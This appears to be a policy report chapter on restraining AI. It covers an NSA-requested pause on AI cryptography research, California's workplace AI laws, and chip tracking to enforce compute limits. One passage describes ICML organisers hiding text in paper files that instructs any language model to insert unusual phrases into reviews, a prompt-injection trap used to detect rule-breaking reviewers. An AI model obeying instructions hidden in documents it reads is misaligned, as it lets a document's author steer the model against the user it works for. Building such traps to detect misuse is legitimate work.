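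The NSA said on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the companies as a defence against foreign spies who were after their models, research and staff. It did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The statement could be accurate even if the NSA did make such a request, since a company can stop one line of research and keep building better models.

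### The rules under consideration

The NSA has also shared proposals for lasting rules with the companies, according to Reuters' two sources. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would be the first to see any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. Companies would have to limit customers' use of AI to search for flaws in cryptographic algorithms.

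Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. A clearance is normally a condition of doing secret work for the government, and officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. No existing law clearly allows the NSA to demand a clearance from a company doing mathematics with its own money, but the agency could write the requirement into contracts, or the companies could agree to it.

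A clearance rule, like wider classification, would shut out the companies' foreign staff unless the companies obtained exemptions for them. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

The first look resembles the review of papers that the NSA obtained in 1981, but it might be compulsory and would come before the wider research community knew of a finding. The NSA would then have to choose between getting a flaw fixed and using it to read foreign messages. Castro's history of the subject gives some reason to distrust that choice. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard used in generating cryptographic keys to weaken it. The standards agency later withdrew the algorithm. Flaws would be more likely to get fixed if another body, such as the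 standards agency, saw findings at the same time as the NSA.

Limits on customers are already taking effect without a published rule. By 8 December Anthropic had barred customers from using Claude to crack encryption, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. Grubbs reports that models have begun to refuse colleagues' requests for help with ordinary academic research, including some requests that the same models would have accepted a few weeks earlier. Grubbs considers the safety concerns legitimate but warns that the NSA "could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot".

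This kind of restriction would be harder to challenge in court than the government's demand that Bernstein get a licence before publishing. An academic whom Claude turns away can still publish anything, and the First Amendment does not oblige a private company to help. To have a case, the academic would need to show that officials had coerced the company.

### Who should decide, and whether a pause helps

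Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to take charge of research into code-breaking. On a podcast aired on 6 December, he called it a "huge national security issue" and said the government should decide who sees such work and when. Unlike a company, officials know which military systems depend on an algorithm and which foreign systems they can already read. But Altman also called encryption a bit of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. His argument therefore gives limited support to similar control over other AI research, and it does not establish that the NSA should be in charge.

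Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The history of the field mostly supports him. British government cryptographers secretly discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and academics in the United States found them independently within a few years. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently. A third company with a similarly capable model could presumably do the same.

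The NSA might not need a monopoly, however, because a delay of some months could be useful if defenders spent it replacing vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But an executive order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the federal government's most important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. A pause among three American companies is unlikely to hold back discoveries elsewhere for that long.

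Castro argues that defenders need this research, because they cannot fix flaws they do not know about. One of his examples is the Clipper chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The government would have held spare keys so it could read messages when authorised. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the design, and the administration eventually dropped the chip. If only cleared staff could have studied it, the public might have learned of the problem much later.

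Goldwasser (2026) similarly argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing cryptography under stress strengthens it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this essay in their joint statement to support the view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. In doing so, they came close to publicly objecting to the policy they were apparently following.

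The strength of this argument depends on what the companies have stopped. They already know about the weaknesses they reported, and organisations can replace the affected systems without further research. But cryptographers need to test the replacements before the world relies on them, and a pause on all AI-powered cryptography research would stop that testing. A pause only on developing attacks against systems still in wide use would avoid much of the harm. Officials would still have to distinguish this work from testing replacements, which is difficult because the usual way to test an algorithm is to try to break it.

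One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. By that measure the company may have given up about two-thirds of its lead, though the comparison is rough because the 90 days refer to the general ability of models and the two months to a delay in one area of research. A Chinese company with an equally good model would still need to choose this problem and use a lot of compute on it. But it might already be working on it, and Americans would not necessarily know.

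A pause protects best against theft, since nobody can steal results that do not exist. It gives no protection against a rival that makes the discovery independently and leaves American defenders less prepared when that happens. If the NSA believes that Chinese laboratories would depend on stolen work, the pause makes sense while the companies' security is poor. If the 90-day estimate is right and those laboratories can do the mathematics themselves, a long pause probably does more harm than good.

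### How far a request can reach

If the anonymous accounts are right, the NSA stopped a line of research at three leading AI companies within a few months, without a statute, a court order or a public announcement. VandeHei reports that the agency also occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. Only his unnamed sources support this part of the account, but it suggests that the government can restrict frontier developers faster by asking than it could under the bills in Congress.

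The companies could agree easily because cryptography research brings in little of their revenue and they could stop it without withdrawing a product. They were also worried about what they had found, and had gone to the government themselves. A request to stop training larger models would cost them far more, and an executive who thought a competitor was ignoring it would have a strong reason to do the same. Because the arrangement is private, neither competitors nor the public could easily find out who had kept to it.

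The NSA has no comparable influence over researchers abroad, or over anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. If an American model refuses to help an academic, they can use a Chinese one, just as customers of American software companies turned to foreign encryption in the 1990s.

The request also didn't address the source of the problem, which is that the companies' models became good at cryptography as they became good at mathematics in general. The NSA says it wants American companies to develop their technology "at full speed". Each new model will probably be better at finding flaws than the last, even if nobody at the company has tried to improve that skill. When the pause ends, or when someone gets around a safeguard, the model available may be considerably more capable than the one that alarmed the agency.

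## Banning AI from jobs and workplace decisions

Workplace bans restrict the people who use AI models, not the companies that build them. No government appears to have banned AI from workplaces in general. Some narrower rules reserve certain jobs for humans, or certain decisions, such as whether to fire someone. Legislators have also tried to stop employers from using workers' data to train AI to replace them, and to make companies disclose when AI is the reason for a layoff. California considered all four kinds of rule in 2026 and passed all but the one on workers' data.

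### Jobs that only a person may hold

California's Assembly Bill 2148, a law of only a few lines that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June 2026, defines a public school employee as a "natural person", the legal term for a human being. According to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 2148*, 2026), the law covers teachers, counsellors, nurses, administrators and contractors who work in schools.

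The bill's first version would have restricted AI and other educational technology in schools and universities, and stopped employers from requiring staff to use it, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026). Legislators cut most of this because they worried about how it would work in practice. The Senate passed the narrower bill by 37 votes to none.

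In August Newsom signed a similar law, Senate Bill 928, for the California State University, the country's largest public four-year university. It requires faculty and the instructor of record, the person officially responsible for a course, to be human. Staff may still use AI tools in their work, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026). Two union bodies sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI, but the faculty union wanted a preventive rule.

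Both laws should be easy to enforce, because every school has a payroll and every course has a named teacher. They also disrupt little for now, since hardly anyone was doing what they forbid. But they only control who may hold a post, so a university could legally cut teaching jobs by putting one instructor in charge of 2,000 students and letting software do most of the teaching and marking. To prevent that, legislators would have to regulate class sizes or the use of AI in teaching, and they gave up on regulating AI use when they narrowed AB 2148.

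California has also barred lawyers from fully delegating core legal work, such as drafting briefs or giving legal judgement, to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A lawyer who has a model write a brief and then edits it would seem to comply. Still, such a rule has more force in a licensed profession than elsewhere, because the lawyer signs the document and can lose the right to practise.

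### Decisions that need a person

From 1 July 2027, California's Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. The bill covers software that uses AI, machine learning or statistics to score, classify or make recommendations about people. If an employer relies primarily on such software, a human must corroborate the result, for example with personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

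The employee must also receive written notice that a system was the main basis for the decision, and can ask which of their data it used. Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*, notes that the law requires a human in the loop rather than banning these systems outright.

Much depends on the words "solely" and "primarily". An employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that a manager made the decision and the software was only one of several inputs. The law partly deals with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once a worker has shown that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers because the employer usually has all the records.

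Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may use the same data as the system, which is one of the bill's weaker points. If a warehouse tracker wrongly records a packer as idle for an hour, a reviewer who checks only the tracker's log will confirm the mistake. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can add punitive damages and legal fees.

Newsom vetoed a wider bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the 2026 bill as a narrower version.

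Some of the best evidence of harm comes from hiring. LexisNexis describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications to 150 employers that used the same hiring algorithm. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% from Asian applicants were for positions where the algorithm disadvantaged their group by the standards of US employment law. Separate California regulations cover discrimination by such tools. Requiring a human to make the final choice would not necessarily help, since human recruiters discriminate too.

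Another law, Assembly Bill 1883, forbids employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional state or collect data from their nervous systems, whether or not a human is involved. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes this as a ban on using biometric data, such as faces or voices, to predict emotions. The wording in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) seems to go further, because its definition of a surveillance tool includes software that collects workers' communications.

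Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has similarly forbidden employers and schools to use AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $500 per violation. If every monitored employee counted as a separate violation, a company with 10,000 employees might owe $5 million, but a small one could treat the penalty as a business expense.

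### Workers' data

Assembly Bill 2027 came closest to a ban on automating jobs. Its author, Christopher Ward, argued that workers should not have to train their own replacements. For instance, a call-centre worker's recorded conversations can be used to train a model to handle customers without them.

An early draft of the bill would have barred employers from using AI trained on worker data to replace anyone's job. In that draft, which is in CalMatters' legislative database (2026), "worker data" included any information about how people do their jobs. Almost any useful office model has probably been trained on such information. CSDA (2026), an association of local public bodies such as water and fire districts, warned that the bill might ban many AI tools, including some that make staff more productive without directly replacing them.

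In April Ward narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027* (2026), the amended version barred employers from using a worker's personal information to train an AI system to replace that worker's job, or giving it to someone else for that purpose. It dropped the restriction on deployment. California's legal definition of personal information excludes data that nobody can reasonably link to a person, so an employer could probably have removed identifying details from its records and trained a model on the rest.

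The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed it. It passed two committees, by votes of 5 to 0 and 10 to 3. But the Assembly's appropriations committee held it back on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026), and it went no further.

### Notice of AI layoffs

California already made large employers give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that these employers did not have to say whether AI or automation was the reason. Senate Bill 951 changes that by requiring the employer to label the notice as a technology displacement, list the jobs affected and say which tasks the AI will take over. It applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees, and a mass layoff means laying off 50 or more employees within 30 days.

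The final law gives workers no extra notice. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) also summarises an earlier draft, which would have required 90 days' notice once AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The draft would also have given displaced workers first claim on the employer's other jobs. Connecticut has required a similar disclosure since October 2026. But a LexisNexis specialist says no US state has yet made private employers do anything to soften job losses from AI.

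New York's legislature passed a broader reporting bill in June 2026. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) explains that the bill would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded ones. Each year they would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The penalty for not reporting would be up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year. As of July, Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill.

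Critics doubt that companies can answer these questions. David Kertai of the think tank ITIF says that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of directly replacing them, so it is unclear when AI has caused a job loss. If two people leave a team of twelve after a bad quarter and the other ten cover the work with AI's help, the employer could honestly attribute the job losses to either AI or the bad quarter.

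The available figures support the critics. The layoff tracker SkillSyncer counted 267 rounds of layoffs by July 2026, and employers cited AI or automation in 56% of them. In a Gallup poll published in June, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. The two figures measure different things, because the first comes from company announcements and the second from individuals, who may not know why they lost their jobs. Employers also exaggerate AI's role. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because stakeholders responded better to that explanation.

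A legal duty could reverse this incentive, because a company that boasts about AI to investors may prefer to give a different reason for dismissals in a public notice. Officials could compare the notice with the company's statements to investors. Oracle, for example, told investors in June 2026 that adopting AI had reduced its workforce, which had fallen by about 21,000 in a year.

Layoff notices also miss people whom companies never hire. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Such a decline can happen without mass layoffs. SB 951 only requires California's employment department to report on the subject by January 2028, including on companies that permanently stop hiring for an occupation. New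 York's bill would require the information to be collected every year.

### Chinese rulings and union contracts

In China, labour tribunals and courts have limited AI-related dismissals by applying ordinary employment law. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data for many years until his company automated the work and dismissed him. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if circumstances change so much that neither side can carry it out. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own business choice and did not count as such a change. A court in Hangzhou also ruled against a company that dismissed a worker after AI took over his tasks and he refused a lower-paid post.

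These rulings make it more expensive to dismiss a worker replaced by AI, since an employer that ends a contract unlawfully normally owes double the usual severance pay or must take the worker back. Employers can still use AI, and they can still choose not to fill the jobs of people who leave.

Unions can negotiate their own rules. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which film and television studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

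Most American workers have no union, but where there is one, it has an advantage over a government inspector because its members are in the workplace. They know how long a script normally takes, notice when a colleague's work changes, and can file a grievance without waiting for an official. California's legislators made use of this in SB 947, whose rules a union contract can override if it says so clearly and contains its own protections against management by algorithm.

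### Why a broad ban would be hard to police

An inspector enforcing a general workplace ban would first need to know what counts as AI. California's laws define it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Read literally, this definition could include a word processor's spelling correction. SB 947 has to exclude spam filters, firewalls, antivirus programs and calculators by name. Software companies also add AI features to products that offices already use, so an employer might break a general ban by installing an update.

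Staff can use AI without their employer seeing it. An accountant can photograph a document with a personal phone, ask a chatbot about it and type the answer into a spreadsheet by hand, leaving no trace of the chatbot on the employer's network. The spreadsheet may look the same as one made without AI. Software for detecting AI-written text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing. Courts have caught many lawyers using AI because their briefs cited cases that did not exist, but this method doesn't catch lawyers who check their citations.

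A rule that a human must decide is also hard to enforce, because approving a decision takes much less time than making it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer system flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. An inspector who looked only at the records would have found a doctor's approval on every rejection. A rule could require a minimum review time or written reasons, but the reviewer could leave the file open without reading it and have a model write the reasons.

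Work can also move abroad, where the ban doesn't apply. A company forbidden to use AI for its bookkeeping could send the accounts to a contractor in another country. Customs officers would not check the files, and the company might not know whether the contractor had used AI. Teaching a class or nursing a patient is much harder to move, which is another reason why California's school law is easier to enforce than a ban on AI in accounting would be.

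### How far people comply

Surveys suggest that many workers ignore their employers' rules on AI. Salesforce, a software company, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries in 2023. Of those who used generative AI at work, 40% said they had used tools their employer had banned. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Nearly half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, and more than half said they had hidden their use and presented AI-generated work as their own. Salesforce and KPMG both sell AI-related services, and people may not report their own misconduct accurately. Breaking company policy is also less serious than breaking the law.

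In a 2023 experiment that helps show what a prohibition achieves, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid online workers to summarise texts and estimated from the summaries how many had used a language model. About 30% had when given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a model and making it more awkward to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share. The effect was considerable even though the request took almost no effort to make and the workers, who were anonymous and earned little from each task, had less to lose than a salaried employee.

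Italy has come closest to a national test. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose significantly. The quick recovery is consistent with programmers regaining access to ChatGPT, although some may have returned to their old methods.

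Kreitmeir and Raschky later repeated the work with more than 36,000 GitHub users and found mixed effects. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code just after the block began, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The large fall in the first study therefore looks like weak evidence of a ban's effects. The block also applied to one product when few people depended on it. Programmers in 2026 would lose far more from a ban and would have a stronger reason to evade it.

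The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main meetings for AI researchers, actively enforced an agreement by some of its reviewers to assess papers without language models. The organisers added text to the paper files that human readers could not see, instructing any model to include certain unusual phrases in its review. The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 of the reviewers who had made the agreement. The organisers checked the cases by hand and rejected 497 papers connected with these reviewers.

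The detected reviews made up about 1% of the conference's total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The trap also missed reviewers who retyped passages into a model instead of giving it the whole file, or who rewrote its answer to remove the phrases. The true violation rate was therefore higher, though nobody knows by how much. The trap still caught about 500 specialists breaking a rule they had accepted, even though people in their field know such traps are possible.

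Employers' compliance with AI laws is no easier to measure. Since July 2023 New York City has required companies that use automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had students check 391 employers, and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. They could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. Employers in California will similarly judge whether they "primarily" rely on a system, but SB 947 puts the burden of proof on them once a case begins.

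Together, this evidence suggests that a ban would substantially reduce AI use without ending it, which might be enough to protect jobs. A company can't replace a department of 200 people through employees' secret use of chatbots, because managers would have to plan the change, buy the software and explain the savings to their accountants. The people who lost their jobs would also have good reason to report the company. An employee who secretly uses AI to finish a report in half the time is much harder to catch, but does less to reduce employment.

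### Would a workplace ban slow research?

A workplace ban could slow AI research by taking away developers' customers, leaving developers less money for compute and experiments. California's 2026 laws will hardly reduce sales, because an employer needs the same software whether or not a human checks its output. Only a ban that stopped companies from buying AI for whole categories of work would have much effect.

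Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If a ban removed a fifth of its sales and costs stayed the same, revenue would fall by $3.4 billion a quarter and the operating loss would rise to about $4 billion. Investors might cover that for a while, but the company also has large spending commitments to meet.

Costs would fall somewhat, however, because answering customers' questions uses chips. In the short run a ban could even help research, because Anthropic has already contracted for much of its computing power and chips that no longer serve customers could run experiments. A chip shortage would come later, when the company could not afford to renew or expand those contracts.

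Growth would also make up for a one-off loss quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 47% higher than the previous quarter's, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. At that rate, Anthropic would recover a lost fifth of its revenue in about seven weeks. But a permanent ban would also slow growth, because it would exclude future customers as well as present ones.

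The effect on investors might matter more than the lost sales. Investors value frontier developers at hundreds of billions of dollars largely because they expect AI to do much of the world's office work. If several large economies credibly and permanently banned that use, developers would find it much harder to raise money for bigger data centres. A ban in one country would have less effect, because companies elsewhere would still buy the models and foreign developers could take over part of the market.

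Research inside AI laboratories could continue unless the ban covered that work too. Even a general ban would probably have exceptions. SB 947 and AB 1883 both exempt certain work required by federal law or contracts on aviation, space and defence, and frontier developers that work for the armed forces would ask for the same treatment. A government that wanted to slow research this way would have to name AI laboratories in the law, and then find a way to detect hidden use by people who understand the software better than inspectors do.

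AB 2027 might have affected research more directly than the laws California passed, although its supporters presented it as a worker protection. Records of skilled people doing their jobs are valuable training data for models meant to do the same jobs. The early draft would have kept much of this material from developers, including records of how their own engineers work. The April version would have done much less, because it exempted data that nobody can link to a person. Other states could revive the broader wording, but developers could still pay people outside those states to produce examples. Models have also already learned a great deal from public text and code.

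### Who keeps the jobs and who pays

A ban protects more jobs as AI improves, but it also costs more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an early AI assistant. On average, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. At that rate, a company that needed 1,000 agents could handle the same number of calls with about 870. A ban would save up to 130 jobs, and the company's customers or shareholders would pay those salaries. If a later model could handle every call, the ban would protect all 1,000 jobs, but the company would be paying for work that software could do for much less.

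The agents keep their wages, which may give each of them a secure life instead of a long search for worse-paid work. The cost is spread over many customers, who may each pay slightly more. Similarly, New Jersey has forbidden drivers to fill their own tanks since 1949, which preserves jobs for petrol station attendants at the drivers' expense. Voters seem content with the ban, and anyone can see whether a station is obeying it.

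Higher prices are easier to accept for petrol than for services that people already struggle to afford. Someone who cannot pay a lawyer might get useful help from a model, and a clinic with too few doctors might use one to treat more patients. A ban in those fields would protect relatively well-paid professionals, partly at the expense of people who now go without their services. Those people's loss is easy to overlook because they would not be told about help they could have had.

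Where companies compete internationally, a ban may not save jobs. A call centre that cannot use AI could lose its contracts to one abroad that can, and its staff would be out of work anyway. Schools, hospitals and courts face little such competition, so rules that reserve their jobs for people are more likely to last. People also often want a human in these places for reasons other than protecting jobs. Parents may think that a teacher's attention is part of what a school is for, even if software explains fractions just as well.

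A government could let companies automate and compensate the people who lose their jobs, which would protect incomes without giving up the extra output. New York's reporting bill began partly as an attempt at this. Senator Michelle Hinchey's first version, in 2025, included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, but she removed it because she had no clear answer when people asked where the money would go. Until legislators can answer that question, workers at risk of being replaced have little reason to prefer compensation to a ban, which would let them keep their salaries.

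Requiring a human to check a dismissal is much easier to justify than banning job automation. The check takes perhaps an hour of a manager's time, and a wrongly dismissed worker can lose months of income. But it does nothing for people whose jobs AI takes over, because an employer that wants to close their department can easily find a human to approve the decision.

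## Finding the computers and keeping a compute limit meaningful

Plans to enforce a limit on training usually start with AI chips, because they are the training input that inspectors can most easily find and count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. A few companies also own most of the finished chips. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

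In *The Closing Window*, Barnett bases a system of restraint on these facts. States would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all AI chips except small groups into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went there too. Companies could keep running existing models. A government with milder aims, such as slowing development or requiring developers to use certain safety techniques, would need much of the same system, because it would also have to know what the chips were doing.

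Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three problems: uncontrolled acquisition, in which new chips reach buyers outside the system; undetected capacity, in which existing chips stay hidden; and escape from control, in which someone misuses chips inside a monitored site.

### Following new chips

Chips not yet made are the easiest to control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors at these plants could record every chip and track it through testing and packaging to a data centre.

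Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, may be the best stage at which to count AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's most advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processors produced. Much of the rest of those processors go into phones, computers and other products that inspectors could ignore.

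Chips can still disappear on the way to the data centre. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Production could also spread to more countries, which would give inspectors more plants to watch and more governments to persuade.

A secret chip factory is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today to make frontier chips in secret, because the plants are so large and complex. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. If tracking failed completely, governments could stop production at the few plants that make these chips, though the host countries would lose a very profitable industry.

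### Registering the chips that already exist

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. In the simplest register, each country lists its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors check a random sample in person, and owners update the register whenever they sell or move a chip. Security cameras show whether the chips have stayed in place. Governments could begin building such a register with existing technology if they were willing to let inspectors in.

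Public information gives some idea of how many chips a register might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million more, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace most of these 3.4 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for a very large training run, but it is unlikely that one owner has gathered them all in one place.

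Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier figure of 15%. Epoch AI, a small research group, built the database from satellite photographs, building permits and company statements. A government could also use customs records and compel answers. But Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could escape notice and together hold a significant amount of compute.

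The most serious gaps would probably be deliberate. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that some might refuse to open their military data centres. Rivals could not then tell whether those centres held anything forbidden.

A chip could also report its own position. A server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. The delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them, since no signal travels faster than light. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who obtained the key could fake the reply, and they doubted in 2024 that existing chips could resist a determined state. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That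 would usually be enough to identify the country but not the building.

Nvidia plans location checks for some cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chip tracking through inspections, company statements or location signals. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

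Moving registered chips into fewer buildings would make cameras, guards and inspections cheaper. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Barnett would start now by limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud services. Universities and small companies would then depend on a few cloud providers, which could raise prices or refuse customers.

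### Checking what the chips do

Once the chips are in a monitored site, inspectors have to establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. One way is to account for every chip's time. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 are unaccounted for. At the rate given in the draft treaty, that is enough for about 7×10²³ operations (FLOP). This is below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ for a single run, but the unaccounted hours from two such months would together exceed it. Inspectors would therefore have to add up small gaps over time and across sites.

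An auditor can check the operator's account by repeating a sample of the declared work on another computer and comparing the results. Small differences in how chips calculate used to force auditors to accept approximate matches, which left room for hidden activity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Naci Cankaya has shown that an auditor who knows how the operator set up the hardware and software can reproduce a model's outputs exactly.

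Auditors can also look for signs of training without reading the data on the chips. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built software that recognises training from memory and power use. Scher and Thiergart favour physically restricting the connections leaving each group of chips, so that they carry enough data to answer users' questions but too little for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run.

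These methods have to work against a state that is trying to defeat them. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart assumed an opponent prepared to spend billions of dollars, and judged that most of the methods needed years of development. Repeating another country's work also requires a computer that both sides trust with their secrets, and American and Chinese officials would each be reluctant to accept one built by the other side.

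If no method convinces both sides, they can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, because the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to all its chips at once. Barnett points out that countries would then lose the benefits of permitted models too. For declared chips, better monitoring would mainly let countries keep more of those benefits during a halt, since governments could enforce one without it by switching everything off.

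### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define a measure's enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, or an equivalent quantity, at which the measure stops being effective. Inspectors can look for very large buildings if a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips, but if it needs only 100, they have to find something that fits in a shipping container.

Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should still work after such a fall, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. Both would become more expensive, since more owners would have enough chips to break the rules. The search for undeclared chips fails much sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten find that it becomes much less effective below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

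A site of that size draws about 10 MW and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In a test by Joshua Clymer, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide total at 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, of which only 335 to 1,325 were above 10 MW.

The 10,000 figure depends on that single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, especially if employees come forward. But the figure also assumes that nobody has tried to conceal the site. If someone has, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they prefer tracking the chips.

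If governments controlled new chips, the hidden stock could not grow, so a thorough search at the start might be enough. But the same chips would become more useful every year as training methods improved.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is *r*, a fall by a factor of *k* takes log *k* ÷ log *r* years. A tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years at the slow rate and under seven months at the fast one. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need only 10,000, the size at which satellites begin to miss data centres.

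After a larger fall, the run would no longer need a specialised building. Going from 10,000 chips to 8, the number in a typical AI server, is a fall by a factor of 1,250. If the run lasted as long as before, that fall would take about 6.5 years at the slow rate and 1.7 years at the fast one.

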